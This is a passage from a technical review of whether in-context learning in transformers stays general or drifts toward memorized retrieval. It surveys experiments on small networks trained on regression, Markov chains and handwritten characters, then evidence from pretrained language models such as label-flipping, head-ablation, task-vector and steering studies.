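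The networks classified handwritten characters with fixed labels, so without using the context they could only recall memorized labels, not retrieve a learned task. Each sequence showed eight labelled characters, three of them from the same class as a final, unlabelled one. To test for learning from context, the researchers randomly labelled two classes 0 and 1 in each sequence, which made the memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while recall of memorized labels improved. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas earlier experiments with the same settings had missed the decline because they ended after 500,000, before the peak.

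More classes raised the peak and slowed the decline, and extra data was not the only reason. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, the decline was slower with 12,800 classes of 20 images than with 1,600 classes of 160. Depth had no consistent effect. The decline also appeared when representations of word pieces from LLaMA language models replaced the characters.

Of the remedies they tried, a moderate penalty on large weights worked best, and it seemed to stop the decline over the training lengths they tested. It helped when applied only to the MLPs or only to the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that it works because storing labels increases the penalty. Such a penalty also changes which solution is best. Training then minimizes the error plus the penalty, so a general procedure with smaller weights can achieve a lower total than more accurate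 recall. A lasting general state is therefore more surprising in networks trained without a penalty, as in the main regression experiments.

### Toward ridge and back

Carroll and colleagues studied the same pattern in regression, where Panwar and colleagues had briefly reported it in 2024. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights on task pools of different sizes, starting from the same initial weights each time. Each larger pool contained all the tasks in the smaller ones. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose for 50,000 steps and stayed constant for another 100,000. They used no weight penalty.

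| Tasks | Error on held-out tasks during training | Predictions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | Dips partway toward ridge, then rises | Retrieval |
| 16 to 128 | Falls toward ridge, then rises to the retrieval predictor's | Retrieval |
| 182 and 256 | Falls toward ridge, then rises partway | In between |
| 362 and more | Falls toward ridge and stays close to it | Ridge |

Held-out error reached its minimum later when the pool had more tasks: after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks, 14,700 with 128 and 29,700 with 256. The two networks that ended between memorizing and the general algorithm were still improving slowly on their training tasks when the runs stopped, so the state they ended in may not be stable.

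Carroll and colleagues explain the turn with a result from Bayesian statistics. For a learner with *n* training samples, the cost of a solution is approximately

*F* = *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

Here *L* is the solution's average loss and *λ* is its local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count. *λ* is lower when many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. The learner favors the solution with the lower *F*. Suppose retrieval has a loss 0.001 lower than ridge but a *λ* that is 50 higher. Ridge then has the lower *F* up to about 670,000 samples, and retrieval has the lower *F* after that. If the difference in loss is only 0.0001, the switch happens at about 7.9 million samples.

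Measurements of *λ* partly support this. Among networks that ended up retrieving, *λ* rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge at about the number where the detour began. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks retrieve only approximately.

On this theory, retrieval should win for every finite pool, because *n* grows faster than ln *n*, but it did not win in the networks with 362 or more tasks. Lack of training time is not an obvious explanation. With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, held-out error was lowest between 28,000 and 40,000 steps, with 100,000 steps at the full learning rate still to come. Error must have risen at least slightly afterwards, so these networks had not completely stopped changing. Lack of storage is not an obvious explanation either, since 362 task vectors contain only 2,896 numbers, although smaller networks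 did have slightly lower thresholds.

A third possibility is that the networks became harder to change. The threshold roughly coincides with a stage at which many weights in a similar transformer had collapsed toward zero. Carroll and colleagues also say that ordinary training may not follow the Bayesian rule, and they leave the question open.

### The case for a lasting general state

Raventós and colleagues tested whether more training would undo general learning. They extended training of their smaller, four-layer transformer, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, from 500,000 to 2 million steps, with 512 sequences per step. The threshold did not move. Well below it, the networks' predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression and then further away. Above it, they kept getting closer until training ended, much like those of networks trained on a new task in every sequence.

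Up to 1,024 tasks, the time of closest approach grew as about *M*^0.47, where *M* is the task count, so doubling the pool delayed the turn by about 39 percent. At 4,096 tasks, the turn would then come less than twice as late as at 1,024. But no turn appeared in any pool of more than 1,024 tasks, even though the runs continued past the time this rule predicted. Raventós and colleagues take this as a sign that networks above the threshold learn differently and are not just undertrained.

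They also averaged the weights of networks trained on finite pools of tasks with those of networks trained on unlimited tasks. With about 8,000 tasks or more in the pool, the averaged network had almost the same training loss as the two it came from, but with fewer tasks its loss was much higher. Networks with large pools therefore seem to settle in the same region of weight space as networks that could not have memorized anything. This comparison was made at the end of training, so it doesn't rule out a slow path out of that region.

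The rule for the turning point is less certain than its neat exponent makes it seem. In Carroll and colleagues' networks, the turn took almost six times as many steps with 128 tasks as with 16, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.84. The learning rate was still rising then, so steps are an uneven measure of progress. In the 2-million-step runs, the learning rate fell steadily to zero after the first 250,000 steps. The last 500,000 steps accounted for only about 7 percent of the summed learning rate, so the networks had little opportunity to drift during them. Carroll and colleagues' runs avoid this problem, but they used about a seventh as many sequences.

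### The case for a slow drift

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that networks with large pools do move toward retrieval, but slowly, and cite the rise in relative distance as evidence. Relative distance can rise even while a network gets closer to ridge, so a falling distance to ridge doesn't rule out a drift toward retrieval.

Their formula also implies a waiting time. Retrieval and general learning have equal weight when the evidence for retrieval equals its extra complexity, which happens after an amount of training

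*N*\* = [ln 2 × (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β) / (γ(*L*_G − *L*_M))]^(1/(1−α))

A larger pool raises the complexity term in the numerator and shrinks the difference in loss in the denominator. The exponent outside the brackets is greater than one, so it magnifies both effects. With α = 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term quadruples the wait even if the difference in loss stays the same. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predict that the wait grows faster than the task count. The wait stays finite because the retrieval predictor always has some advantage on a finite pool.

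This prediction is compatible with the exponent of 0.47, because the exponent describes when networks begin to leave ridge, while the waiting time describes when retrieval takes over. A network could begin to turn early but take a very long time to finish. The formula changes smoothly, which makes it harder to explain why the turn suddenly disappears above 1,024 tasks. Some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks also stopped moving toward retrieval earlier than the formula predicts.

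Turnbull and Simon also expect networks to memorize eventually, because they regard general learning as unfinished memorization. Neither account includes a limit on how much a network can store, and such a limit could stop the drift toward memorization.

### Two boundaries for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues propose that whether generalization lasts depends on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, their networks go straight to retrieval. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000, they form an induction head, generalize and later begin to retrieve. Above that, Gibson and colleagues expect the networks to keep generalizing indefinitely.

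The evidence for the lower boundary is much stronger than the evidence for the upper one. The researchers located the lower boundary by searching for the number of chains at which an induction head first appeared within 10,000 steps, then moved it by changing the speed of the competing circuits. They could not observe the upper boundary in the same way, because the loss of networks with many chains kept falling gradually, and however long they trained, a longer run might have ended in retrieval.

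They measured a waiting time instead. It starts with the sudden drop in loss when the induction head forms, and ends when the training loss falls below that of 2-Gen, which is impossible without some memorization. They took the median wait of four networks at each number of chains, *K*, and fitted a curve that grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)² and becomes infinite at 7,000 chains.

The table compares this curve, without the offset the researchers added, with a wait that grows as the square of the task count and never becomes infinite. Both are relative to the wait for 1,000 chains.

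| Chains | Boundary at 7,000 | Square of the task count |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 36 |
| 6,900 | 3,600 | 48 |
| 10,000 | No retrieval | 100 |

Good data below 6,000 chains could separate these two curves. But the fit had an adjustable exponent, boundary and offset, and other curves without a boundary could match it more closely. The two curves differ most clearly just below 7,000 chains, where the waits would be longest and hardest to measure.

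The other estimate of the boundary comes from a straight line through the shares of memorized chains, which reaches zero at about 5,000. The line's slope depends on the cutoff for counting a chain as memorized. Extending the line to zero also requires the strong assumption that the number of stored chains eventually falls as the pool grows. If a network could store a fixed number of chains regardless of pool size, the share would shrink in proportion to 1/*K* and never reach zero. The number could fall if the chains interfere with one another or each appears too rarely, but the line alone doesn't show that it does.

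Some limit on storage is still likely. The network's dimensions imply about 90,000 weights, roughly as many as there are numbers to store for 1,000 chains. In the minimal network with only a recognition head, removing one of the second MLP's two hidden layers lowered the upper boundary about tenfold, while adding a layer to the first MLP hardly changed it. The bottleneck therefore seems to be looking up the stored probabilities rather than recognizing the chain. These boundaries also come from runs of only 400,000 steps each.

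The figure of 7,000 is best read as a rough estimate for one small network, and the boundary should be higher for a larger one. At that boundary, memorization stops giving any advantage. Full retrieval is projected to end much earlier, at about 256 chains, above which the end state combines memorized and unmemorized chains. In much of the range between the two boundaries, a network may therefore never reach pure retrieval, and the intermediate regime could last as this mixture.

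A storage limit explains the regression results less well. Raventós and colleagues raised the threshold of their smaller transformer by making it wider or deeper, but widening the larger one had no effect. Carroll and colleagues' network stayed near ridge regression even though its list of tasks was tiny compared with its number of weights. The drift may end for different reasons in different set-ups.

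### The reverse order

Yan and colleagues describe networks that develop in the opposite direction, from retrieval toward general learning. At first, the networks placed held-out tasks largely among the common ones, and only later separated the two.

The unequal task frequencies probably explain much of this. Three common tasks dominated training, so a network could remove most of its error by storing three solutions, far fewer than the number of tasks at which general learning begins. Most of the remaining error then came from rare tasks, which are much harder to store, so a general procedure became worth learning. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that unequal frequencies can also delay general learning. In-context learning peaked much later when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank than when all classes were equally frequent. It never appeared when frequency was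 inversely proportional to the square of the rank, which made a few classes dominate.

The difference may also come partly from what the researchers measured. Yan and colleagues looked at where internal states lie, and the states for a held-out task can lie among those for common tasks before the network retrieves anything accurately. Gibson and colleagues, whose networks began with 1-Gen, looked at predictions. Training on the same tasks with equal frequencies and applying both measures would separate the two explanations.

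The reverse order is also little evidence about whether general learning lasts. With 1,024 rare tasks, each rare task supplies about one sequence in 10,000, the same share it would have in a pool of about 10,000 equally frequent tasks. If memorizing a task requires seeing it many times, general learning could fade only long after these runs end.

### Longer runs and better controls

Training longer at a constant learning rate would remove one doubt about the existing evidence, but a falling loss would still be ambiguous. The network could be memorizing the training tasks or getting better at the general algorithm. The right baseline is a network trained for just as long on unlimited tasks, which can improve only by getting better at the general algorithm.

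Gibson and colleagues test for memorized chains by measuring the gap between the network's loss and 2-Gen's on each task, and the same score could be used to detect drift. Chance variation of about 0.001 nats hides slight memorization of a single chain, but if the variations are independent, the average over 10,000 chains would be accurate to about 0.00001 nats. An experimenter could track this average for seen and held-out tasks throughout training, in both the network of interest and the baseline. A growing advantage on seen tasks would reveal a drift long before the network looked like a retriever. If the advantage stayed at zero, or levelled off at a small value, over runs many times longer than the predicted wait, the case for a lasting state would be much stronger.

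Two further experiments could identify what keeps a network general. The first would train a network on a small pool of tasks until it retrieves, then gradually add tasks until the pool is well above the usual threshold. If the network still had a lower training loss than the general predictor, that would mean ordinary training fails to find a retrieval solution that the network is able to store. The second would take a network that has settled near ridge and cut its pool to 64 tasks. If the network has become hard to change, it should move to retrieval much more slowly than a new network trained on the same 64 tasks.

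## What pretrained language models show

A pretrained language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Nobody can list or count the tasks in that text, say how often each occurs, or tell where one ends and the next begins. Researchers therefore can't compute a retrieval predictor, which requires a list of the tasks, or a general predictor, which requires a known source of tasks. They can compare a language model with the two strategies only indirectly.

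It is also hard to be certain that a task was held out. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, cite contamination levels of 1 to 45 percent across widely used benchmarks and argue that even access to the full training text would not rule out an overlap. A retrieval predictor can do well on a task that never occurs in the text if the task is close to one that does.

### Substitutes for held-out tasks

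Researchers instead alter familiar tasks, or build tasks from random material, so that a stored solution should fail.

| Test | Example | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" at random | The model can recognize the task without correct pairs | Whether it could learn a new rule from correct pairs |
| Arbitrary labels | Reviews marked 0 or 1, with the meaning of each redrawn for every prompt | The model uses the pairing of texts and labels | Whether it retrieves sentiment classification and learns only the names of the labels |
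| Flipped labels | Praise marked "negative" | The context can override the usual answer | Whether the model retrieves the usual answer and reverses it |
| Unnatural transformations | "run" becomes "runrun" | The model can follow an unusual rule | Whether similar rules occur in puzzles or computer code |
| Random sequences | Repeating a string of unrelated words | The model has not stored this particular sequence | Whether copying is itself a familiar task |

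Flipped labels distinguish the strategies most clearly, because a stored solution gets every answer wrong. But with two labels, the model only has to learn whether to reverse its answer, which is much less than the eight unknown numbers of a regression task. Failure is also hard to interpret, since a model that strongly prefers the usual answer may just need more examples.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* used random and arbitrary labels in 2023 to separate task recognition from task learning. It tested models from three families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 percentage points after eight examples, but larger models and longer prompts hardly improved on this. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose with model size and prompt length. After 16 examples, the largest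 GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the correct ones.

The researchers concluded that models of every size can recognize tasks, but only large ones can learn them. They also acknowledged that a model might link the new labels to concepts from pretraining, which would make "task learning" an advanced form of recognition. Their results therefore don't show that large models have a general learner like those found in models trained on regression or Markov chains. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is correlated with worse in-context learning. This doesn't establish that the competition makes in-context learning worse.

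### Removing attention heads

There is causal evidence that recognition and learning, in this narrow sense, depend on different parts of a language model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) scored each attention head in six models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, for recognition and for learning. A head scored high for recognition if its output lay mostly in the directions that stand for the label words, and high for learning if, within those directions, its output favoured the correct label over the others.

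They then removed the top 3 percent of each kind of head and tested the models on seven datasets with eight examples per prompt. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the labels in the prompt from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Removing the learning heads reduced this share by only about 10 percent, but reduced accuracy by about 30 percent. It made little difference when the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left nothing to learn from the pairs.

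Part of this result follows from how Yang and colleagues chose the heads, since removing heads that promote label words should make label words rarer. A larger problem is that their division differs from the one between retrieval and general learning. A model can identify the label words by copying them from the context, without retrieving a stored solution. Induction heads carry out general learning in Markov chain networks, but in these language models they overlapped mainly with the recognition heads. The top 10 percent of induction heads ranked on average near the top 20 percent for recognition and only near the middle for learning. The experiment shows that language models have separable parts, but these parts do not correspond one to one with the circuits of the small networks.

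### Flipped labels during pretraining

Recent results with flipped labels differ sharply. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters a few flipped examples from each of eight classification tasks. The models never answered correctly under the flipped meanings.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that models can follow flipped labels, but not reliably. They used longer prompts, with 24 to 100 examples, and tested many pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). On eight sentiment and topic datasets, the models repeatedly switched between giving the usual label and the flipped one. On some datasets, such as the long film reviews of IMDB, the smaller models kept to the usual labels throughout, while the larger ones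 often followed the flipped labels.

The most abrupt switch came in a different test, which gave the model a series of sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a last sum that broke the pattern. The larger OLMo model solved 81 percent of these last sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. This test provides less evidence about retrieval, because the model can already do the arithmetic and gets the wrong answer by following the context too closely.

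Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets was stable over the same period. The switches also appeared in the answer probabilities, so they are not only an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. One further training step barely changed the behaviour, even with a high learning rate, and averaging the weights of five successive versions of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them.

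They suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which prevail. But the tests on saved versions are observational and do not reveal any circuits. The switches were also largely specific to a dataset. The correlation across versions was only 0.43 between IMDB and SST-2, another set of film reviews, and close to zero between sentiment and topic datasets. A model therefore doesn't seem to enter a state of retrieval or learning that covers all its tasks.

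Neither transient generalization in small networks nor the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives a reason to expect a model to lose an ability and regain it within a small fraction of its training.

### Evidence from the context and from steering

A language model can also change its answers abruptly as its prompt grows. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this with a Bayesian model of how a language model adopts a persona. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples answered as, for instance, a narcissist would answer them, then asked whether it would say certain statements. They also added a steering vector to the model's internal activations. This vector was the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

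Their formula for the log odds that the model answers in line with the persona is

log odds = *am* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *N* is the number of examples, *m* is the strength of the steering, and *b* is the model's initial preference. The other three numbers are constants fit to the model's average answers. Examples add evidence with diminishing returns, as training does in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering of a given strength shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the context, so it acts like a change in the prior.

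If *b* is −6, *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5, the log odds reach zero after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this number to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, so it changes most around the point where the log odds are zero. Without steering, it rises from 27 percent at 25 examples to 73 percent at 49.

Across five persona datasets, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results. The steering results are causal, because they come from changing the activations and observing the effect on the answers. But they hold only within a limited range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

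The same formula also described a sentiment task with permuted labels. The model has plausibly stored personas already, while permuted labels are closer to a new rule. If both produce the same S-shaped curve, we can't use the curve to determine whether the model is retrieving or learning.

The curve may still help explain the switches during pretraining. If a version of a model is near the crossing point for a given prompt, a modest change in its initial preference could reverse most of its answers. Wen and colleagues used a fixed number of examples for each dataset, so a small shift near the crossing point would look much like a large change in computation. Testing each version with several prompt lengths would distinguish the small shift from the large change.

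### Task vectors for familiar and altered tasks

Yan and colleagues looked for the geometry of their small transformers in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 familiar word tasks, such as translating English into French or giving the antonym, with 20 examples per prompt. They also made an altered version of each task, in which the answer was, for example, the first letter of the input word, the word written twice, or the usual answer spelled backwards. They computed a task vector for each familiar task and measured how much of the variation in a model's internal states lay in the space these 12 vectors span.

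| Prompts | Share of variation in the task space, 11 models | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Altered tasks | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary prose without a task | −0.12 to 0.05 | 0.38 |

The figures come from the layer where familiar tasks fit best, near the middle of each model. A negative share means the task space fits the states worse than the states' average does. In a related test with five familiar tasks, the largest weight on a task vector identified the task no better than chance after one example. It identified the correct task at least 97 percent of the time after four examples and every time after 20, when the weight on the correct task averaged about 0.95. For altered tasks, the largest weight reached only 0.37 to 0.51.

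Familiar tasks therefore converge on their task vectors much as seen tasks do in small transformers. The evidence about altered tasks is weaker, because their states lay outside the task space, but so did the states for prose with no task. A better control would be a familiar task left out of the basis. If its states also lay outside the space, we could conclude from the distance only that the altered tasks differ from the 12 in the basis, and nothing about how the model solves them.

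The geometry also does not guarantee that a model solves the familiar tasks. In one of the Llama models, the median accuracy on them was only 8 percent, yet the task space accounted for 55 percent of the variation. Yan and colleagues describe all their evidence from pretrained models as observational and leave causal tests like those on their small networks to future work.

### Weights on personas

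In their second experiment, Yan and colleagues treated a persona as the task. Each prompt lists statements that one persona would make and ends with a cue for another statement. They expressed the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at this cue as a weighted combination of three persona vectors. The table shows the weight on the psychopathy vector when the prompt lists psychopathic statements.

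| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The rise looks like a posterior concentrating on one persona, and the gradual path between its two ends is more informative than the ends themselves, which the method largely fixes. Without statements, all three prompts are identical, so each persona has a weight of one third. The persona vectors come from other prompts with 128 statements, so a weight near one at that length mainly shows that different statements from the same persona lead to similar internal states.

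Another test is evidence against reading the weights as a posterior over the three personas. In prompts with 32 statements, the researchers mixed psychopathic statements with statements from someone interested in science. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements, whereas a posterior would change much more sharply. If each statement favoured its own persona by only 2 to 1, 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones would favour psychopathy by 65,536 to 1. The weights behave more like a running summary of the prompt's contents. This comparison assumes that the model treats the statements as coming from one speaker.

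In the yes-or-no format of Bigelow and colleagues, the weights had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's log odds of answering as the persona would. Both quantities grow with the length of the prompt, so a high correlation was likely anyway. Steering along these persona vectors would test whether the model uses them.

### Copying sequences that cannot be in the training text

Niu and colleagues tested models on sequences of randomly chosen words instead of familiar tasks. In the simplest test, a model sees a random pattern, some unrelated words and then the start of the pattern again, and must supply the word that followed it the first time. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. These sequences almost certainly never occurred in training, so the models could not have memorized them.

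However, accuracy was lower for patterns made of rarer word pieces, with correlations of around −0.7 between accuracy and a measure of rarity. Inserting random words into the pattern also lowered accuracy. For ten-word patterns, inserting ten words lowered the accuracy of the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters) from 99.9 to 70.7 percent.

The failure was clearer in a test with lists of four words. The answer in every example was the word at the same position, and the model had to give the word at that position in a new list. The largest Pythia model was right 78 percent of the time for the first position and 90 percent for the last, but only 22 percent for the second and 30 percent for the third. Choosing a word at random would be right 25 percent of the time.

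Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorization nor a symbolic algorithm that works regardless of its inputs. The results on random sequences are strong evidence against pure memorization. The dependence on rarity doesn't imply retrieval, because a general copying procedure would also make errors if the model represented rare word pieces poorly. The position test is stronger evidence of a limited procedure because it used common words.

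### Changing the training data

The small-model picture also includes the causal claim that training on more tasks favours general learning. Few experiments have tested anything similar by changing a pretrained model's training data. Wen and colleagues continued to train one version of the larger OLMo model on different selections of its original data. After training on a random selection, the model kept switching between arithmetic and continuing the pattern in the test with sums. After training on data that had earlier favoured one of these behaviours, it settled on that behaviour. This supports the idea that training data influence which solution a model adopts, but Wen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it did not vary the number of tasks.

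Tabular models allow more control. Such a model reads table rows in which one column's value is known and predicts that column's value for another row. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned one on ten tasks, so they knew which tasks and rows this stage of training contained. To test whether the model had stored a row's label, they gave it a context containing only one copy of that row for each possible label. This context gives no clue to the right label, so any systematic advantage on trained rows must come from the weights. They compared trained rows with similar untrained ones and used the model from before fine-tuning to correct for rows that were already easy to predict.

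When the model trained repeatedly on the same contexts from a single task, stored answers were detectable in eight of the ten tasks. The signal was moderate. Given one trained and one untrained row, the best score identified the trained row 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Joint training on several tasks with randomly sampled contexts reduced the number of affected tasks from five to one.

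This fits the finding that varied training discourages memorization, but the number of tasks and the sampling of contexts changed together, so either could be responsible. The probe also detects only pure memorization of individual rows. It would miss a model that recognized a table and retrieved a stored rule for it, because that model would do equally well on trained and untrained rows.

Researchers could test this more directly by adding a family of artificial tasks, such as Markov chains written in ordinary words, to a language model's pretraining text. They could then vary the number of chains and calculate both reference predictors for that family, even though the tasks in the rest of the text still could not be counted.
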